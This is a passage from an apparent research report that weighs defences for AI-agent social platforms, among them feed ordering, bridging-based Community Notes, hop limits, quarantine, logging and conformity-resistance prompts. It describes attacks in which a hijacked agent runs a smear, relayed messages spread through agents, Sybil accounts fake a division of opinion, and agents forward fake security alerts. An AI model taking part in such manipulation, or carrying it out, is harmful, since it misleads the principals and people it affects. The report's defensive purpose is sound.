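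In the simulation by Larooij and Törnberg, showing posts in chronological order made attention much more equal. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts and from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers. But chronological order also strengthened the link between an account's political extremity and its influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more when the rest of the feed is neutral. Giving less prominence to posts with many reposts halved the highest repost total without this side effect, though it reduced inequality less than chronological order did.

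Another option is to give each agent a slightly different order, so that a single early leader doesn't reach everyone. The noise that Roytburg and Ippolito add to their ranking scores is large. If two posts' scores differ by d, the chance that the higher-scoring post appears above the other is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/5))

A post with ten times as many votes as another of the same age scores 1 point higher, so it ranks above the other for only 55 per cent of agents. With a thousand times as many votes, it ranks higher for 65 per cent. An hour's difference in age is worth 4.5 points, so the newer post ranks higher for 71 per cent. An attacker would gain little from fake votes under this formula, but honest votes would do little to lift a good post either. Roytburg and Ippolito treat the noise as a fixed part of their simulator, so their work shows how to keep agents from all seeing the same list, but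 not how much this reduces herding.

Platforms can also change what they show about a post's author. When Li's team displayed the two news posts under a celebrity's name with a verified label, actions per round rose from 0.23 to 0.35. *LLMs Trust Their Own* found that a peer's stated credentials affected conformity more than shared group membership did. Hiding names and titles would therefore make a hijacked account like Bob's less useful to an attacker, but it would also keep readers from discounting accounts with a history of false claims. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, hiding users' biographies made little difference.

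Settings that seem unrelated to the feed can decide whether such a test finds an effect. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) compared a chronological feed with recommended ones. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, agents nearly always reached the limit, so they were equally active with every feed. With a limit of 20, they took 16.9 actions with one recommended feed and 15.6 with the chronological one. Prompts that asked for more realistic behaviour cut activity to about two actions and reduced or removed the difference.

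Measuring whether a false claim spread is difficult too. In exploratory work, Usman and Williamson tried several remedies for misinformation. A keyword search found no honest agent repeating the claim, but some posts closely paraphrased it. Two language models that judged the agents' positions agreed only 43.6 per cent of the time and disagreed about whether the remedies helped, so the researchers decided not to rank the remedies.

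### Requiring agreement across divided groups

Community Notes on X does not let a majority decide alone. Volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who normally disagree both find it helpful. The software estimates their viewpoints from past ratings by fitting this model:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's term + note's term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

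The rater's term measures how generously that person rates in general. The product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note's own term is what remains after the model accounts for generosity and shared viewpoint. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses the note's term to measure how helpful a note is to raters with diverse viewpoints. This term also determines whether X displays the note.

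Suppose a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, the baseline is 0.5, and each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1 and no general bias. If everyone in the first camp finds a note helpful and everyone in the second doesn't, the model fits the ratings perfectly with a viewpoint of 0.5 for the note and an own term of 0. This remains true if the first camp supplies 80 per cent of the raters, so a large group can't publish a note through numbers alone. If both camps find the note helpful, its viewpoint is 0 and its own term is 0.5.

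There is evidence from live use that displaying notes slows the spread of false claims among people. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared.

The main drawback is that good corrections on divisive subjects often stay hidden. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims of a rigged vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement disputed the claims. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none got enough support across viewpoints to appear. The same rule on an agent forum could leave a smear without a visible correction as long as one group believed it.

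AI systems have been able to write notes since September 2025, but human ratings still decide which notes X displays. Miller and colleagues, who work for the company that runs the system, report that the company's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes that reached Helpful status in June 2026. A writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. An AI writer that submits many poor notes therefore has its quota cut.

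A separate field test had less favourable results. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.1 per cent of a language model's notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0 per cent of human notes. However, only 1.1 per cent of the model's notes were rated unhelpful, compared with 4.1 per cent of human notes. The model submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which biases the comparison against them. DiResta's own AI writer had trouble finding sources because many government websites block automated visitors. DiResta also found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

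All of these results depend on human raters. If the raters were agents running on the same model, they might judge most notes alike. The software would then find no opposing camps, the viewpoint product would stay near zero, and the note's own term would absorb whatever the agents agreed on, including a shared mistake. A false note that fooled every agent would score as high as a true note that persuaded raters with opposing views.

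Giving agents different personas could create camps, but agents running the same model would share its blind spots whichever camp they were in. An attacker could also fake a division by splitting Sybil accounts into two groups that rate unrelated notes in opposite ways, then having both endorse the same false note. A better version for agents might require agreement between different models, but the platform would need to verify which model each agent uses, and that is difficult when agents run on other companies' servers.

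### Slowing a claim and tracing its source

In its report on the smear campaign and related attacks, Microsoft Research recommends that platforms limit how often agents act and how many times they can pass a message along, quarantine content that seems to be spreading maliciously, and slow viral spread in other ways. It also recommends checking that sources are independent, logging which agents told what to whom, and giving people a reliable way to intervene. The report does not measure the effect of any of these steps.

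The smear drew 299 comments despite the platform's 30-minute wait between posts. A cap of five comments per agent in each thread would have removed 103 of Bob's 108, leaving at most 196, but all 42 agents could still have joined in. On Moltbook, it was often unclear how much of a change in activity was due to a new limit.

A hop limit restricts how many times agents can forward a message. The relay-game message passed through six agents, returned to the first and kept going, using more than 100 model calls that the victims' principals paid for. A limit of three hops would have kept the message from reaching about half the group. It would not have stopped the onboarding-buddy attack, because the agent wrote a new message, which a counter attached to the attacker's message would not have counted.

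A platform can connect the two messages only if it records what an agent read before it wrote. The simulator in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* does this. Each time an agent sees a post, the simulator logs why the post appeared, such as whether the agent follows its author, and the chain of influence behind it. Researchers can then separate direct influence from influence through intermediaries.

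This is harder on a live network. An agent that reads twenty posts and then writes one has twenty possible sources, and the operator can't tell from a log of what it read which of them influenced it. The operator also can't see what the agent read on other sites. But if Alice contacted Bob and the other agents through the platform's own messages, a message log would have recorded those contacts shortly before the smear. Keeping such a log would reduce privacy, because it would contain the principals' confidential business as well as the attacker's messages.

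Quarantine would hide a suspicious thread until someone has checked it. The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of quarantined threads that are harmless. Suppose 1 per cent of fast-growing threads are smears, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of harmless threads. Only about 15 per cent of the quarantined threads would be smears. The rest could include urgent warnings, like the privacy manifesto that spread across Microsoft's platform after the attacks.

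Human review could release those warnings, but agents that run every few minutes can cause a lot of damage before a person looks. Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agents, since agents on Microsoft's platform forwarded fake security alerts to their principals.

### Making agents doubt their peers

Microsoft Research also recommends that developers train models to treat other agents' messages as untrusted. It says agents should require a stated reason before they act and should not believe a claim merely because many peers repeat it. An agent that followed this advice too strictly would also ignore true warnings.

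*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured this trade-off in 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then again after seeing a unanimous answer from simulated peers. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when the peers are wrong. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the peers are right. The table shows both measures without intervention and how they changed with Reflection, a prompt that has the model review its answer.

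| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity | Change in resistance, points | Change in receptivity, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 74.9% | 59.6% | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Hard science, multiple choice | 41.1% | 70.0% | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Obscure facts, open answer | 17.8% | 94.3% | +10.0 | −8.0 |

Models gave in most on obscure facts, which, like the truth of the accusation against Charlie, they could not work out for themselves. Reflection made models more resistant on all three sets but also made them reject more valid corrections. On the general-knowledge questions, reflection would improve accuracy only if cases where peers misled a correct agent were about twice as common as cases where peers could have corrected a wrong one. That may be true during an attack but is unlikely otherwise.

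Four other prompts had a similar trade-off. One, much like Microsoft's advice, told models to change their answer only for a reason they could name. On general knowledge, it raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. Attackers can also supply reasons. Wrong peers that added a one-line explanation changed 24.9 per cent of right answers, while those that gave only the answer changed 22.8 per cent. Peers that claimed to be certain changed 18.6 per cent.

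A source that the agent can't check may make its judgment worse. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested how agents respond when a user, not a peer, disputes their answer. When the user cited a source that the agents couldn't check, some became more likely to give in and worse at telling valid corrections from manipulation. Two GPT-6 models were best at telling them apart, giving in mainly when the user was right. However, they accepted fewer valid corrections than the other models, which all accepted at least 79 per cent.

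Having the model reason through the question before answering was the only method that improved both measures, and it worked only where the model could derive the answer. In mathematics and the physical sciences, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, neither changed significantly. Hussain and Nielbo expect that letting agents look up the answer would help in those subjects, but they have not tested this. To check the accusation against Charlie, an agent would look in the platform's logs.

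Keeping correct objections visible also helps. When one peer gave the correct answer and the others a wrong one, models abandoned 15.3 per cent of their correct general-knowledge answers instead of 22.8 per cent, and 54.9 per cent of their correct answers about obscure facts instead of 71.0 per cent. A peer who gave a different wrong answer from the majority made no reliable difference. Readers of the smear would therefore have been better protected if downvotes could not hide the objection from the agent that called it a witch hunt. The peers in this study were scripted and spoke only once, so the effect could differ in a long thread.

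### Evidence and costs compared

| Measure | Failure addressed | Kind of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding vote counts | Herding on totals | Simulations with mixed results | Readers lose a sign of quality |
| Delaying vote counts | Cascades from early votes | Calculation only | Quiet posts never show a total |
| Chronological order | Runaway popularity | Simulation with less inequality | Rewards frequent posting and may favour extreme accounts |
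| Random variation in order | All agents following one early leader | Simulator design, effect not measured | Good posts reach fewer agents |
| Agreement across groups | Voting by a large bloc | Live use with human raters | Corrections on divisive topics stay hidden |
| Rate and hop limits | Flooding and relayed attacks | Reasoning from observed attacks | Slows true warnings |
| Quarantine | Fast-spreading false claims | Recommendation only | Hides harmless threads |
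| Logs of messages and reading | Attackers who work through others | Used in a simulator, untested as a defence | Privacy |
| Human intervention | Damage that agents don't notice | Recommendation only | Slow, and needs staff |
| Prompts to resist peers | Conformity | Controlled tests on 23 models | Agents reject valid corrections |
| Independent checking | Fabricated corroboration | Controlled tests, with gains only for answers models can derive | Computing time and access to records |
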